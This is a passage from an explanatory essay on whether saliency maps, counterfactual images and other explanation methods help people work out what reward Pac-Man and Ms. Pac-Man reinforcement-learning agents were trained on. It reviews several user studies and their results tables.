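People have this bias because they learn games by sorting objects into kinds and working out what causes what. They expect a bright region to match the agent's concept of an object, and a sequence of bright regions to match a strategy. In one claim from the survey, researchers wrote that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" because the bright area moved from the other cars to the mileage board shortly before the agent reached its target.

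### The cookie claim in testable form

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every such claim in a fixed form:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

The behaviour, B, commits the researcher to something we can observe. The 2021 claim about cookies leaves it out. We can complete it in at least two ways:

- **Dependence:** {cookies} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to predict reward from the remaining cookies}, resulting in {a value estimate that falls when we delete cookies, but not when we delete pieces of wall}.
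- **Pursuit:** {cookies} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to steer towards cookies}, resulting in {detours to cookies that we place away from its usual route}.

The dependence version doesn't quite fit the template, because Atrey and colleagues use "behaviour" for actions over many frames, not for a value estimate. The payment claim doesn't fit at all, because it is about why the agent learned R.

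Even the claim "cookies are salient" needs careful reading, because Atrey and colleagues measure an object's salience as the map's average brightness in a small box around it. By that measure, "ghosts are salient" would have been just as true at Point 1 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the map was bright across the whole screen.

### Viewers who don't know the reward

If a map shows what an agent is rewarded for, someone who doesn't know the reward should be able to work it out from the map. Several researchers have tested whether people can do this, using Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards.

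Participants in earlier studies had less demanding tasks. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match saliency maps to the Pac-Man clips they came from, but they could do this just by comparing where the objects were, without understanding anything about the agent.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three agents. One received the game's normal reward, one received reward only for power pills, and one received the normal reward plus a large penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers recruited 133 people online and taught them the rules of the game. For each agent, participants watched a video of five scenes with the score hidden, described the agent's strategy, and picked the objects they thought mattered most to it, up to three from a list of six. They also saw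 the agents in pairs and chose which one in each pair should play on their behalf.

The participants were split into four groups. Two groups saw randomly chosen scenes, and two saw scenes in which the agent's best action had a much higher predicted value than its second-best. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map overlaid in green on the video. Participants earned points for picking the right objects and lost points for picking wrong ones.

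| Scenes | Saliency map | Average score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of scenes clearly affected how well people identified the important objects, but the maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random scenes, people who saw maps did worse at identifying the important objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement, so they can't say whether this drop was due to chance.

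The maps may have helped a little with the written descriptions. Among people who saw the selected scenes, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50, though this difference was not quite significant either. Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. This was a fair reading of the maps, but it didn't help anyone tell an agent trained on power pills from one trained on the normal reward.

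The viewers' mistakes may therefore be partly due to the agents. Huber and colleagues suggest that their agents did not attend directly to the objects that earned them reward. If so, even a perfect reader could not have found the reward on an accurate map. These maps broke down the predicted return of the chosen action, so they serve a purpose fairly close to that of a value mask.

Some viewers misread the maps, however. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned which information was important spread its attention widely, and people thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. Anyone looking at the value mask at Point 1 could make the same mistake. Participants with some training in AI seemed to benefit more from the maps when choosing between agents, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

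### Pictures of what would change the agent's move

A counterfactual image is a version of the screen altered just enough that the agent should make a different move. Suppose Pac-Man takes a long way round to a pill. If the agent would take the short way on a screen without the ghost, the ghost probably explains the detour. A saliency map could mark the ghost, but it wouldn't show that the agent would take the short way if the ghost were gone.

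In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to alter a game screen so that the agent would choose a different, specified move. The network treats the screens that lead to each action as a category and learns to turn a screen from one category into another, as similar networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. On three Pac-Man agents, the altered screen produced the intended move in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method.

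The researchers then showed people five scenes from each agent and asked them to pick up to two objects that were most important to its strategy. One agent had learned from the normal reward, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another had learned from a reward for power pills only, and the third from a small reward for every step it survived. People earned a point if they picked the object that matched the agent's reward and no other object except Pac-Man. Someone who picked one object other than Pac-Man at random would average 0.6 out of 3.

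| Images shown with each scene | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals, older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Counterfactuals, new method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new images roughly doubled the score, which suggests that people can learn something about an agent's reward from a picture if it shows what would change the agent's behaviour. But part of the gain may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed those who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. This removed seven people from the group with the new images and none from the group without images, which had no counterfactuals to ignore. The people left in the group with the new images may therefore have been more careful.

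The images did not help people choose the right agent to earn points or survive, nor did they make people more satisfied with what they had seen. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.77 among people who saw no counterfactuals and 3.20 among those who saw the older kind, even though the second group scored higher on understanding the agents.

Another approach is to have the agent estimate the reward from each source separately, so that it has one prediction for cookies and another for ghosts. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested this idea with human participants, using Pac-Man and a driving game. According to Huber and colleagues, participants reached 60% of the maximum score in a similar task. However, the agent and its reward have to be designed for this from the start, so the method can't be applied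 to a finished agent such as Mask A3C.

### Naming the reward

The most direct test is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with rewards for four different goals: eating dots (the cookies), eating power pills and blue ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of an agent's decisions and chose which of the four goals it had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

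| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

People did no better with the saliency map than if they had guessed, but their answers weren't random. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent had learned to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. People felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on the map, but only 24% of these were correct.

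The description of the next action did little better than the maps, so the maps aren't the only problem. One decision may reveal too little about what an agent has learned to seek over a whole game.

The results for expected rewards are more relevant to the value estimate. These viewers saw each expected reward separately, which is more information than V contains. Yet they did well only at identifying the agent that was trying to lose a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three agents was close to chance. Knowing how much reward an agent expected, and when, was evidently not enough for people to work out where the reward would come from.

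The videos worked least well for the agent trained on dots. People answered 46 times that it was after power pills and ghosts, and only 41 times that it was after dots. An agent hunting power pills also eats the dots along the way, so the two goals can look much alike.

These participants were members of the public, and some said that the task or the explanations confused them. The study also had no attention checks during the main questions. Experts might do better, but a fair test would use experts who don't know what the agent was rewarded for. Itaya's team could run that test by training Mask A3C with and without points for cookies, then asking colleagues to tell the agents apart by looking at their value masks.

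### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Researchers can still use these maps to find things to check. After their maps showed Ms. Pac-Man agents tracking corridors instead of ghosts, Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that the agents received zero when a ghost caught them. They suggested that this signal was too sparse for the agents to learn that being caught was bad, but they didn't test the explanation by adding a penalty. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to explore what an agent may have learned, then testing those ideas by experiment.

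Practice has been slow to change. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed work up to 2024 and found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers on explaining agents. This measure differs from the earlier survey's 7%, because a user study can show that people understand an explanation without showing that it is true. But Beylier and colleagues still cited the 7% figure in 2025, and warned that reading a few isolated frames invites "post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias".

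Their remedy is to add up the saliency on each object over many screens, follow it through training, compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis with other mapping methods and check the result against behaviour. This makes reading a map less subjective, but someone still has to choose which objects to measure. For Ms. Pac-Man, Beylier and colleagues measured saliency on Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit, the lives and the score display, but not on the cookies.
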